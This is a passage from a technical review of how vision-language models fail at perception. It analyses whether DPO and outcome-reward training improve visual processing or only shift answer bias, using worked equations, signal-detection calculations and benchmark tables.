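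The effect was much weaker outside those scenes. On photographs, the same model rose from 75.0% to 80.6% where height was misleading and from 77.5% to 78.9% where size was misleading. Gemma-4-12B fell from 60.3% to 52.6% on photographs where size was misleading. On an ordinary depth benchmark, the change lowered Qwen3-VL-8B from 95.7% to 93.5%. Real photographs contain other cues to depth, and the model already used its depth signal fairly well there.

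The corrected errors may also not have been decision errors. Strengthening the signal worked at the objects' positions but did little at the last position. Depth information may therefore have been lost between the encoder and the answer, which this report defines as a recognition error even though the encoder had captured it. The same question applies to the recoloured bananas, because patching showed that the colour was still mainly in the image positions partway through the network.

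### How the errors divide by task

Most of the evidence for decision errors comes from large, plain attributes, such as the colour of a whole object (a blue banana, for example) or the order of two big shapes. Each of these attributes spans many patches, so the encoder is unlikely to miss it. The pictures also contradict a strong expectation, which makes a decision error more likely. A faint nodule or a line of small print spans few patches and contradicts no strong expectation, so these results cannot establish how models fail on such details.

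Dividing each gain in accuracy by the original error rate gives a rough estimate of the share of errors a model could correct with information it already had. The table lists this share for the experiments that strengthened or highlighted the model's own signals without using the correct answer. The figures are net of answers that went from right to wrong.

| Task | Errors in which a probe could read the right answer | Errors corrected by strengthening or highlighting |
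|---|---|---|
| Colour of a recoloured object, better steering method for each model | probably most | 14–29% |
| Counting one to nine parts in an edited picture | 50–63% | no such test |
| Depth order in rendered scenes, Qwen3-VL-8B | at least 98% where height misleads | 50–82% |
| Depth order in photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B | at least 30% where height misleads | 6–22% |
| Text in documents and photographs, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 | no such test | 11–21% |
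| Direction of an arrow in a diagram | few, if any | no such test |

Neither column measures decision errors exactly. The first can be too high because a probe may perform computation that the model did not. The second can be too low because the change may be too crude to help, or too high because highlighting can also correct a search error.

Most errors on recoloured objects are probably decision errors, though steering has corrected fewer than a third. For edited counts, a reasonable estimate is that about half are decision errors and the rest are search and recognition errors. In misleading rendered scenes, most errors occur after the encoder, either when the model carries depth information to the answer or when it makes the final choice. In photographs, perhaps a quarter of depth errors occur after the encoder.

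Search and recognition errors probably account for most of the misses on small print and small objects. Crops of the relevant objects removed about nine in ten of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors on V\*, while highlighting corrected at most about a fifth of errors on text. For arrow direction, nearly all the errors may be recognition errors, since neither the model nor a probe on its encoder did much better than guessing.

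## The argument that preference optimization only changes which answer is chosen

A model shown a blue banana may encode the color correctly but still answer "yellow". Training can correct this error by moving probability from "yellow" to "blue", without improving the model's visual processing. One theoretical argument is that preference optimization does little more than shift probability between answers in this way. It rests on three premises. First, the ideal result of the training is the starting model with its answers reweighted. Second, a model with a frozen vision encoder cannot be more accurate than the encoder's output allows. Third, the two answers in a preference pair often depend on the same visual evidence, so their effects on visual processing largely cancel. The first two premises are mathematically sound, but they rule out much less than the conclusion requires. The third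 holds only for some pairs.

### Reweighting the starting model's answers

The reweighting formula behind DPO gives the answer probabilities $\pi$ that maximize the reward $r$ minus a penalty for straying from the reference model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the answers that $\pi$ produces. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, finds the best $\pi$ by rewriting the objective as a single divergence plus a constant:

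$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

$Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one and does not depend on $\pi$. The objective is therefore highest when the divergence is zero, which means $\pi = \pi^*$.

Suppose the reference model gives "blue" a probability of 0.30, the reward is 1 for "blue" and 0 for everything else, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The formula multiplies the odds of "blue" by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which raises its probability above 99.9%. If the reference model had given "blue" a probability of one in a million, the same reward would raise it to only about 2%. An answer with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero, so in this sense the ideal solution can only promote answers that the reference model already gives.

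But the formula applies to each picture separately, with a reward that can differ between pictures. A model that ignores images might give "blue" and "yellow" probabilities of 0.30 and 0.60 for every banana. If the reward favours "blue" for blue bananas and "yellow" for yellow ones, the formula's ideal solution answers almost perfectly on both, although the starting model could not tell them apart. The formula doesn't limit how well the trained model can tell pictures apart, because it takes the right reward for each picture as given. A new picture comes with no reward, so the model has to work out the answer from its own vectors. Whether training teaches it to do that depends on the network, which the formula leaves out.

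Rafailov and colleagues proved that the answer probabilities of some model can express any such reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, but a given network may not be able to become that model. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that the derivation assumes the probability of every answer to every prompt can be adjusted separately. A real network has far fewer weights than there are combinations of prompt and answer, so changing one probability changes others. They show that DPO then finds the nearest reward the network can express, and that which reward is nearest depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data.

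Their example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single weight $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so all three are equally likely at $\theta = 0$. Nearly all the training pairs compare the first answer with the third, and the first is better, so DPO raises $\theta$. This also makes the second answer less likely, although it is the best of the three. With $\beta = 10$, the probabilities become roughly 37%, 30% and 33%, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.97. None of the preference labels was misleading, and more data in the same proportions would not help.

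*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that shared weights can let DPO raise the probability of a good answer that appears in none of the training pairs. This is one explanation for why preferred and rejected answers sometimes both become less likely. If both are mediocre, the probability may be moving to a better answer. Without shared weights, DPO can just as easily raise the probability of a bad answer that is absent from the data. The paper also proves that the KL divergence between the DPO-trained model and the reference model can be infinite, because DPO's loss measures the distance between them only on the answers in the training pairs. DPO in practice may therefore move outside the starting model's range of answers, even though the ideal solution stays within it.

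Such side effects appear in practice. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that DPO on human preferences about chat answers significantly lowered scores on unrelated common-sense and mathematics tests. Training on descriptions of bananas could plausibly also change how a model interprets other images, for better or worse.

### What a frozen encoder allows

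The second premise concerns the information that reaches the language model. If the encoder $E$ is frozen, everything after it works from the vectors $E(m)$ and the question $q$, so

$$\text{accuracy} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{m,q}\Big[\max_y P\big(y \mid E(m), q\big)\Big]$$

$P(y \mid E(m), q)$ is the probability that $y$ is the correct answer to question $q$ for a picture with vectors $E(m)$. No training of the parts after the encoder can beat always picking the most probable answer.

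Suppose the encoder gives identical vectors for every picture in a test, and the right answer is "A" for 70% of them and "B" for the rest. A model that chooses "A" half the time gets 50%. If it chooses "A" for a random 70% of the pictures, it gets 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The most it can get is 70%, by always choosing "A". Training that raises the score from 50% to 70% this way doesn't improve the model's vision, and the model would still get 50% on a test with equal numbers of "A" and "B".

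Now suppose that the two answers are equally common and that the vectors separate them with 90% accuracy, but a language prior keeps the model's accuracy at 60%. Training can raise it to 90% without changing the encoder. How much of this gain counts as better seeing depends on why the model was at 60%, which hit and false-alarm rates can help determine. In the table, "A" is the answer to detect. The figures for the informative vectors assume normally distributed evidence and equal error rates after training.

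| | Says "A" when A is right | Says "A" when B is right | Accuracy | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical vectors, before training | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Identical vectors, after training | 100% | 100% | 70% | 0 |
| Informative vectors, strong prior for "B" | 20% | under 0.1% | 60% | 2.56 |
| Informative vectors, poorly used | 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.51 |
| Informative vectors, after training | 90% | 10% | 90% | 2.56 |

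In the third row, the model already discriminates as well as it ever will, but its criterion for answering "A" is too strict. This is a decision error, and moving the criterion corrects it. In the fourth row, accuracy is the same, but the model's answers use little of the information in the vectors. The language model may be attending to the wrong patches or failing to extract what they show, so training that raises $d'$ to 2.56 may be correcting search or recognition errors.

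The bound is also looser than it looks, because two different photographs rarely produce exactly the same vectors. For a picture of 448 by 448 pixels, Qwen2.5-VL's encoder turns about 600,000 colour values into 1.3 million numbers, so it doesn't have to map different pictures to the same vectors. If every picture had its own vectors, the bound would be close to 100% for any question with a definite answer. The practical limit is what a language model can learn to read from the vectors with the available training data, which is harder to calculate.

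Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, measured how much a model can gain with its encoder frozen. They used outcome rewards rather than DPO, but the same bound applies to both. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems, which raised its accuracy on new problems from 17.5% to 41.3%. They then repeated the training with a plain grey canvas in place of every image. This second model reached 30.0% when tested with real images, about half the gain. Neither model improved by more than four points when tested without images. The second model got better at answering questions about images without seeing any during training, much as in the second worked case. Better formatting does not explain most of this improvement, because the grey-canvas model still made about half the gain on questions where the starting model already gave an answer in usable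 form.

The other experiment supports the opposite conclusion. Ye and colleagues drew plots of labelled points and asked, for example, for the $x$-coordinate of the lowest point. The question does not name the point, so the model has to find it before reading its position. Each plot is paired with another that differs in one fact, such as the horizontal position of the lowest point, so a model cannot learn a single answer to the question. They froze the encoder and projector of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained only the language model, on 2,880 questions about plots with 8 or 12 points. On new plots with 20 points, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. The model also improved on questions it had not trained on. Accuracy rose from 62% to 95% when the question named the point, and from 61% to 89% when an arrow marked it as well.

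The first 30 steps of training on the real plots raised accuracy at finding unnamed points to 74%, while the same number of steps on grey canvases produced essentially none of this gain. A change in which answers the model favours cannot explain the difference. On plots where the starting model could not identify the right point, training with images raised accuracy from 14.3% to 62.9%, so much of the improvement was in search. The encoder already supplied enough information, and the language model learned to find the relevant part. These plots are clean and synthetic, and DPO on ordinary pairs may not have the same effect, but training with a frozen encoder can clearly change more than the final choice of answer.

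Developers can also leave the encoder trainable, in which case the bound can move in either direction. When Ye and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model on geometry for 400 steps with a trainable encoder, its accuracy on geometry rose from 17.5% to about 44%. But on pairs of plots where it had to locate a named point correctly in both plots, its accuracy fell from 45.5% to about 41%. The experiment does not show how much of this loss arose in the encoder, and measuring that requires separate tests.

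### Whether the visual signal cancels

The third premise has its most detailed defence in the theory behind P²-DPO, a method that builds preference pairs by altering the image. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P²-DPO*, divide a model's weights into a vision-dominant set $\theta_1$ and a language-dominant set. DPO changes the first set in proportion to

$$\Delta(\theta_1) = \nabla_{\theta_1} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid m, q) - \nabla_{\theta_1} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid m, q)$$

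An answer's gradient is the direction in which to change the weights to make that answer more likely. Most preference data comes from lightly editing a model's answer to remove errors. Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that an answer and its edited version depend on the image to about the same degree, so their gradients nearly cancel and the visual weights hardly change.

The step from equal dependence to cancellation is the weak point, because it relies on a link between how much an answer depends on the image and the size of its gradient. *P²-DPO* presents this link as a proposition in the main text but as an assumption in the appendix. Even if the link holds, two gradients of the same size cancel only when they point in the same direction.

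A small model with only two answers shows why this matters. Let the logit of "blue" exceed that of "yellow" by $s = w \cdot v + b$, where $v$ is the visual vector, $w$ determines how the model reads it and $b$ is the language prior. If $p$ is the probability of "blue", the gradients with respect to the visual vector are

$$\nabla_v \log p = (1-p)\,w, \qquad \nabla_v \log (1-p) = -p\,w$$

At $p = 0.5$, the two answers' gradients with respect to the visual vector have the same size and opposite directions, so subtracting one from the other gives $w$, which is twice as large as either. The two answers depend on the image equally, and the training signal to the visual vector is as strong as it could be. If the encoder is trainable, this signal also updates the encoder.

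Any computation that helps both answers equally does cancel. Recognizing that the object is a banana makes "the banana is blue" and "the banana is yellow" more likely to the same degree, so this pair teaches the model little about recognizing bananas. A correction that changes only tone or length does not train the model to interpret the image differently. Zhang, Li and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the visual update, and this limit shrinks as the edit gets smaller. But the limit includes a constant for how sharply the gradient can change between similar answers, which they do not measure. Replacing "yellow" with "blue" changes only one word but can reverse the gradient.

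The effect of one pair also depends on the other pairs in the data. Suppose the preferred answer is "blue" for a picture of a blue banana and "yellow" for a picture of a yellow one. At the start of training, the two pairs change the language prior $b$ by equal and opposite amounts, which cancel. The change to $w$ is proportional to $v_{\text{blue}} - v_{\text{yellow}}$, the difference between the two pictures' vectors. This change trains the model to read colour from the image, and it is zero only if the encoder gives both pictures the same vectors, as in the first worked case. But if "blue" is the preferred answer in nearly every pair, the model can satisfy most of them by raising $b$, without learning to use the image.

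Zhang, Li and colleagues expect a larger signal from pairs whose rejected answer comes from a damaged image, because such an answer depends less on what the original image shows. But this weaker dependence does not guarantee that the rejected answer has a small gradient. DPO scores both answers against the original image, so a confident wrong answer may have a large gradient regardless of which image produced it. These pairs may well work better, but the theory does not establish that. Their measurements suggest that ordinary pairs have some effect on visual processing. After standard DPO on human corrections, LLaVA-1.5-7B concentrated its attention slightly more on the text it needed to read, although its accuracy did not improve.

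### Answers that the starting model finds improbable

*P²-DPO* also contains a stronger claim, that DPO cannot learn a preferred answer if the reference model would almost never give it. The argument concerns the factor that scales each DPO update:

$$\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w), \qquad \hat r_w = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m, q)}$$

with $\hat r_l$ defined in the same way for the rejected answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues reason that as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)$ approaches zero, the fraction goes to infinity and the weight $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$ goes to zero, so the gradient vanishes for the most informative answers.

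Training starts from a copy of the reference model, so the denominator cannot shrink while the numerator stays where it was, as it would have to for this claim to be true. If the reference model gives the preferred answer one chance in a trillion, so does the model at the start of training, and the weight is 1/2, as for any other pair. The update shrinks because the model learns the answer, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the weight would still be about 0.06 even if training made that one-in-a-trillion answer certain and left the rejected answer's probability unchanged.

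Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) made a more careful version of the claim earlier, in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*. They state that the weight is 0.5 before the first update and argue that it then collapses, because a small absolute rise in a tiny probability is a huge relative rise. They do not prove that this happens after a single step, but it could for long answers. Suppose the reference model gives the tokens of a 100-token answer an average probability of about 14%. If training raises this to 22%, the log probability of the whole answer rises by about 50. With $\beta = 0.1$ and no change in the rejected answer, the weight falls to about 0.007. Much of that rise could come from learning the writer's phrasing, so the model may still get the colour of the banana wrong when the updates become small.

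The weight also falls when the rejected answer becomes less likely. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) finds that the loss lowers rejected answers faster than it raises preferred ones. This is because the slope of the loss with respect to each answer's ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is inversely proportional to that ratio. Once the preferred answer "blue" has doubled in probability and the rejected answer "yellow" has halved, the slope for "yellow" is four times as steep. A model can therefore reduce the loss on a pair largely by making the rejected answer less likely.

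Both papers also argue that the KL penalty makes such answers impossible to learn, because it becomes infinite when the reference probability is zero. But a language model's output step gives every token a probability above zero, so the penalty is large but finite, and such answers are hard to learn but not impossible. Making a one-in-a-trillion answer certain adds 27.6 to the divergence, which at $\beta = 0.1$ is a penalty of 2.76 units of reward. Under the ideal solution, the answer would need a reward advantage of that size just to be as likely as not.

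Yang and colleagues try to get around this limit by making corrected answers more probable before applying DPO. GPT-4V corrects the model's answers with minimal edits, the model is fine-tuned on the corrected answers, and DPO then uses the fine-tuned model as its reference. They report that LLaVA-1.5-7B, trained this way on 4,800 examples, had a hallucination rate on AMBER 13.26% lower than the previous best method achieved with 16,000. The gain may come partly from easier optimization and partly from the corrections, which contain facts about the images that the model had missed.

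Preferred answers from people or stronger models thus add information that the starting model may never have produced. Outcome-reward training lacks this source. But the added information covers only the training images. To answer correctly about new images, the model must learn a way of reading its vectors that also works for them, and the bound still applies if the encoder is frozen.

### Whether training goes beyond what the starting model can sample

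A related dispute is whether outcome-reward training only reweights answers. If it does, the starting model should solve the same problems as the trained model, given enough attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model gets right at least once in $k$ sampled answers. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts ($1 - 0.99^{256}$).

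*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after outcome-reward training on mathematics, programming and visual mathematics. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another run, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. The starting models also assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes good solutions more frequent without adding new ones, and that it narrows the range of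 problems a model can solve.

In the visual experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry and found the same pattern on two other benchmarks. With so many attempts, a model could guess correctly by luck, so they removed multiple-choice questions and read the reasoning for some of the hardest problems. Both versions of the model had at least one valid solution for seven of the eight problems checked. This eases the concern for mathematics, but pass@k is almost useless for simple perceptual questions, because ten coin tosses will answer a yes/no question correctly at least once 99.9% of the time.

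In the same study, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions scored well above the model it started from at every number of attempts tested. This supports the view that training on answers from outside a model can give it new abilities, at least in mathematics.

Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025), in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, found a case where outcome-reward training did go beyond the starting model's samples. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write out the moves for pictured mazes with paths of up to five steps. They gave partial credit for each correct move before the first mistake so that the model could also learn from mazes it never solved. The table compares the two versions' success rates with that of random guessing when only the path length is known.

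| Steps | Random moves, one attempt | Before training, one attempt | After training, one attempt | Before training, 1,024 attempts | After training, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 26.3% | 74.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 1.1% | 61.1% | 69.0% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 29.9% | 17.0% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 7.6% | 0% | 100% |
| 6 | 0.02% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 41.0% |
| 8 | 0.002% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

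The starting model failed every five-step maze in 1,024 attempts, and the trained model solved all of them. Shen and colleagues call this decisive evidence of new behaviour. It is a convincing counterexample to the claim that training never gets past the starting model's samples. It is weaker evidence about the model's vision, because the starting model did worse than chance. Five random moves per attempt would solve about 63% of these mazes within 1,024 attempts. The starting model must therefore have kept producing answers of the wrong kind, perhaps too short or in a poor format. Training may have taught it to see walls, to plan a route or simply to write plausible sequences of moves, and the experiment does not separate these possibilities.

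The model's performance on real maps, which it was not trained on, suggests that it learned more than a format. On trail maps, the average length of its routes fell from 2.29 to 1.47, on a scale where 1 is the shortest possible. On long questions about transit maps, however, its accuracy rose only from 6.0% to 7.5%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can produce new abilities, in this case in language models given problems in a planned order of difficulty. The disagreement may therefore be partly about training methods, since a model can learn to solve harder problems with the help of easier ones or partial credit.

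Gains on basic visual tasks have been smaller. *BabyVision* (2026) tested outcome-reward training on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which scored 13.1% on the paper's benchmark before training. The training raised that score by 4.8 points. Tasks that require following a line or something similar across a picture benefited less. The paper's explanation is that the training mainly encourages longer written reasoning, and these tasks are hard to put into words.

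Even where Yue and colleagues are right, their result does not show that perception stays the same. Before Ye and colleagues trained their model on plots, it could already find the unnamed point and read its coordinate 42.5% of the time. Training raised that to 87.5% on new plots, which is a large improvement in search. But pass@k with many attempts might show no gain, because the model could already produce correct answers before training.

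## Preference pairs that differ only in their text

Training on a preference pair may not teach a model to use the image if the model can identify the answer people preferred from the text alone. Wang and colleagues deleted the images from a set of preference pairs to test whether the images mattered.

### Training with the images removed

Bunny, a model with 3 billion parameters, was trained twice with DPO on the same 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without them. The pairs came from *Silkie* (2023), which collected 80,000 instructions with images, had 12 vision-language models answer them and used GPT-4V to choose between the answers. Both versions of Bunny were given images in the test, MMHalBench, where GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 6. The version trained without images scored about the same as the other, or slightly better.

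Wang and colleagues conclude that DPO had learned preferences about text and neglected the images. The result does show that these pairs could produce the whole measured effect without any visual information, but that effect was very small. Ordinary DPO raised Bunny's average grade only from 2.11 to 2.28 and lowered its hallucination rate from 58% to 56%. That drop is about two answers out of MMHalBench's 96, and each rate has a sampling error of about five percentage points. Two training runs that barely change a model will produce similar scores whatever the model learns. AMBER would have been a better test, because ordinary DPO lowered Bunny's hallucination rate there from 64.9% to 58.9%.

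Results from one small model also can't establish what DPO does in general. The same pairs worked badly on LLaVA-1.5-7B too, whose MMHalBench hallucination rate rose from 57% to 65% after ordinary DPO, so the problem may be weak training data rather than a limit of the method. Equal scores can also hide different changes. For example, Ye and colleagues' training on grey canvases helped with geometry but hardly helped with finding points on plots.

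The study closest to a replication tested reward models, which score answers, rather than DPO. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2 to pick the preferred answer in pairs from three datasets. With images, it was right on 87.1% of new pairs from Silkie, 100% from POVID and 87.0% from RLHF-V. When trained and tested without images, it was still right on 85.4%, 99.5% and 85.5%, respectively.

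The reward models relied on text even when they had images. Their average accuracy fell from 91.4% on new pairs from their own dataset to 68.1% on pairs from the other two datasets, and a model trained on POVID did worse than chance on one of those two. Li and colleagues also found that, on the unfamiliar datasets, the models with images were on average 39.5 points less accurate on pairs that a text-only model got wrong than on pairs it got right. Some of those pairs may be harder, but a gap this large suggests that the two kinds of model had learned much the same rules. DPO's probabilities also define a reward, so it can learn the same shortcuts.

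### What gives the preferred answer away

Length is the most obvious cue. The preferred answer is the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs but only 31.5% of POVID pairs. When Li and colleagues balanced the lengths in their tests, text-only accuracy dropped only slightly, so there must be other cues. POVID's developers made rejected answers by inserting hallucinations into correct ones. The insertions were often irrelevant to the question, so a model can learn to reject irrelevant detail whether or not the detail is true.

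A model can also learn to distinguish preferred from rejected answers by their writing style. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, built pairs for their method HA-DPO by having a model describe 2,000 photographs. GPT-4 compared the descriptions with human annotations and corrected the errors. When the corrected descriptions were used directly as preferred answers, they differed in style from the rejected ones, and training eventually left the model repeating a single word. Having GPT-4 rewrite both answers solved this problem, but a model could still distinguish them without the image by learning which objects tend to appear in rejected descriptions.

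Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, give a formula that shows why DPO accepts such shortcuts. They split the model's preference for the better answer into a part that it has without the image and a part that the image adds:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m, q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid m, q)} = \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid q)}}_{\text{text}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m, q)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid q)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid m, q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid q)}}_{\text{image}}$$

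Suppose a model assigns two captions equal probability without the image, but with the image it makes the correct one twice as likely as the other. The text part is 0 and the image part is 0.69. Training then makes the correct caption eight times as likely as the other, for a total of 2.08. The model may have learned to rely more on the image, with the image part rising to 2.08. Or it may have learned to assign lower probability to captions that mention knives, as the wrong one does, with the text part rising to 1.39 and the image part staying at 0.69. DPO's loss is the same in both cases.

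Feng and colleagues also compared a LLaVA model's last-position vectors for 200 samples of original pictures and copies with key content removed. The two sets of vectors largely overlapped before and after DPO. This is weak evidence that DPO did little to make the model more sensitive to the missing content. Vectors for different pictures vary so much that the two sets could overlap even if removing content shifted every vector.

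Preference pairs can teach a model to discount images. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026), the preferred answer stated a fact and the rejected one followed false evidence in an image. After DPO on 1,834 such pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed misleading images less often. Its reliance on the image fell slightly when the image and text were in one order, and its existing preference for text became much stronger when they were in the other.

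### Better discrimination or a stricter criterion

Learning from text could still reduce hallucinations, for example by making a model's criterion $c$ stricter without changing its sensitivity $d'$. Zhao and colleagues report their POPE results in enough detail to calculate both.

On the adversarial questions, HA-DPO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 79.76% to 81.46%. Its precision $P$, the share of its "yes" answers that were right, rose from 74.43% to 77.99%, while the share of questions to which it said "yes" fell from 60.90% to 56.20%. Half the objects are present, so the hit rate (also called recall) is twice the "yes" share times the precision. Before training,

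$$H = 2 \times 0.6090 \times 0.7443 = 0.907, \qquad F = \frac{H(1-P)}{P} = \frac{0.907 \times 0.2557}{0.7443} = 0.311$$

After training, the hit rate is 0.877 and the false-alarm rate 0.247. Converting these rates with $z$ gives

$$d'_{\text{before}} = 1.32 + 0.49 = 1.81, \qquad d'_{\text{after}} = 1.16 + 0.68 = 1.84$$

and $c$ goes from −0.41 to −0.24. The criterion moved, while the change in sensitivity is smaller than the sampling error of either estimate (about 0.06). If only the criterion had moved, accuracy would have reached 81.1%, so the shift explains about 1.3 of the 1.7 points gained.

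By the same calculation, $d'$ rises somewhat more on the easier POPE questions, by 0.14 with random absent objects and 0.11 with popular ones. Even these rises may not be gains in sensitivity, because the formula assumes that evidence varies equally for present and absent objects. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) tested nine ways of correcting a model's answers without training it. All nine raised precision by 3 to 6 points and lowered recall by about 4 to 6. One of them, uniform suppression, apparently makes "yes" less likely by the same amount for every question. That should leave $d'$ unchanged, but the reported rates imply a rise from 1.95 to 2.14.

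HA-DPO's most impressive result is hard to interpret. HA-DPO raised MiniGPT-4's accuracy on adversarial questions from 51.3% to 75.7%, but the model had previously answered "yes" to 98.4% of them. The model's calculated $d'$ rises from 0.80 to 1.40, although the starting value depends on about 5 misses in 1,500 questions. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that $d'$ and $c$ cannot separate sensitivity from bias when hit rates are this close to 100%. When MiniGPT-4 described photographs, its share of hallucinated sentences fell only from 47.3% to 44.4%, so most of the improvement on yes/no questions did not carry over to descriptions.

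Few studies of vision-language models report sensitivity ($d'$) and bias ($c$). *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) reports both for a video task on which Qwen2.5-72B scored 60% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58%. Both models had a $d'$ of 0.51, but Gemini was strongly biased towards "yes" ($c = -0.70$, compared with 0.08 for Qwen), so the difference in accuracy reflects bias rather than sensitivity.

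*When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) reports enough data to compare several kinds of preference training. Its benchmark, HalluScope, extends POPE to many more images and kinds of object. The table gives $d'$ and $c$, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures for present objects and for plausible but absent ones.

| Model | Preference training | Hits | False alarms | $d'$ | $c$ |
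|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 94.9% | 41.5% | 1.85 | −0.71 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 9,000 pairs that differ in details | 88.4% | 25.2% | 1.86 | −0.26 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 9,000 pairs, half of each type | 80.8% | 15.3% | 1.89 | 0.08 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 9,000 pairs where one answer adds an object | 74.7% | 11.1% | 1.89 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | full mixture of pairs | 93.3% → 92.0% | 14.7% → 15.2% | 2.55 → 2.44 | −0.22 → −0.19 |
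| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | full mixture of pairs | 94.1% → 93.9% | 19.3% → 17.8% | 2.43 → 2.47 | −0.35 → −0.31 |

Changing the pairs moved LLaVA's criterion by almost one unit but hardly changed its sensitivity. Khayatan and colleagues attribute the lower hit rate to the larger number of pairs in which the preferred answer denies that an object is present. They also tested six other versions of LLaVA, trained with four DPO recipes, and their $d'$, calculated the same way, was between 1.73 and 1.90. The benchmark's labels come partly from other models, and labelling errors could hide a small gain in sensitivity. Still, the results are strong evidence that these recipes mostly changed LLaVA's tendency to answer "yes".

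The Qwen models needed no such correction on direct questions, but they often accepted false assumptions in questions. For example, they might describe the logo on a batter's cap when there was no cap. Training raised Qwen2-VL's rate of rejecting these assumptions from 58.0% to 82.8%, but did not improve its object recognition.

This could be caution too, so the model also needs testing on questions whose assumptions are true. Khayatan and colleagues report results on a separate benchmark with 750 true and 750 false assumptions. After training, Qwen2-VL went from accepting 88.0% of the true assumptions to 69.6%, and from accepting 80.8% of the false ones to 25.0%. It had become more cautious, but its $d'$ also rose from 0.30 to 1.19. Direct recognition had not improved, so the model most likely began to use what it could already recognize, which corrects a decision error. Qwen3-VL rejects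 81.6% of false assumptions on HalluScope without this extra training, so newer models may already have learned much of what it teaches.

### What the trained models leave out of captions

Captioning has no fixed list of questions, so AMBER's coverage has to substitute for the hit rate. The table shows coverage and hallucination rates before and after preference training. Most of the models are from 2023, and the last three rows come from more recent experiments.

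| Starting model | Training | Coverage | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | RLHF-V | 51.0% → 46.1% | 36.4% → 25.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | HSA-DPO | 51.0% → 47.3% | 36.4% → 13.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | HA-DPO | 51.7% → 49.8% | 35.0% → 30.9% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | ordinary DPO on HSA-DPO's kind of pairs | 53.2% → 53.2% | 31.0% → 19.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Silkie | 53.2% → 55.8% | 31.0% → 29.0% |
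| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIR-DPO, $\beta = 0.2$ | 51.7% → 46.6% | 35.0% → 14.7% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | CHAIR-DPO, $\beta = 0.2$ | 53.2% → 49.7% | 38.4% → 14.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | DA-DPO | 68.0% → 57.6% | 48.8% → 42.3% |

In *RLHF-V* (2023), people corrected the hallucinated parts of a model's answers, and the corrected answers became the preferred ones. Its row is only a rough comparison because Wang and colleagues list it under LLaVA-1.5-13B, but its developers started from the Muffin model.

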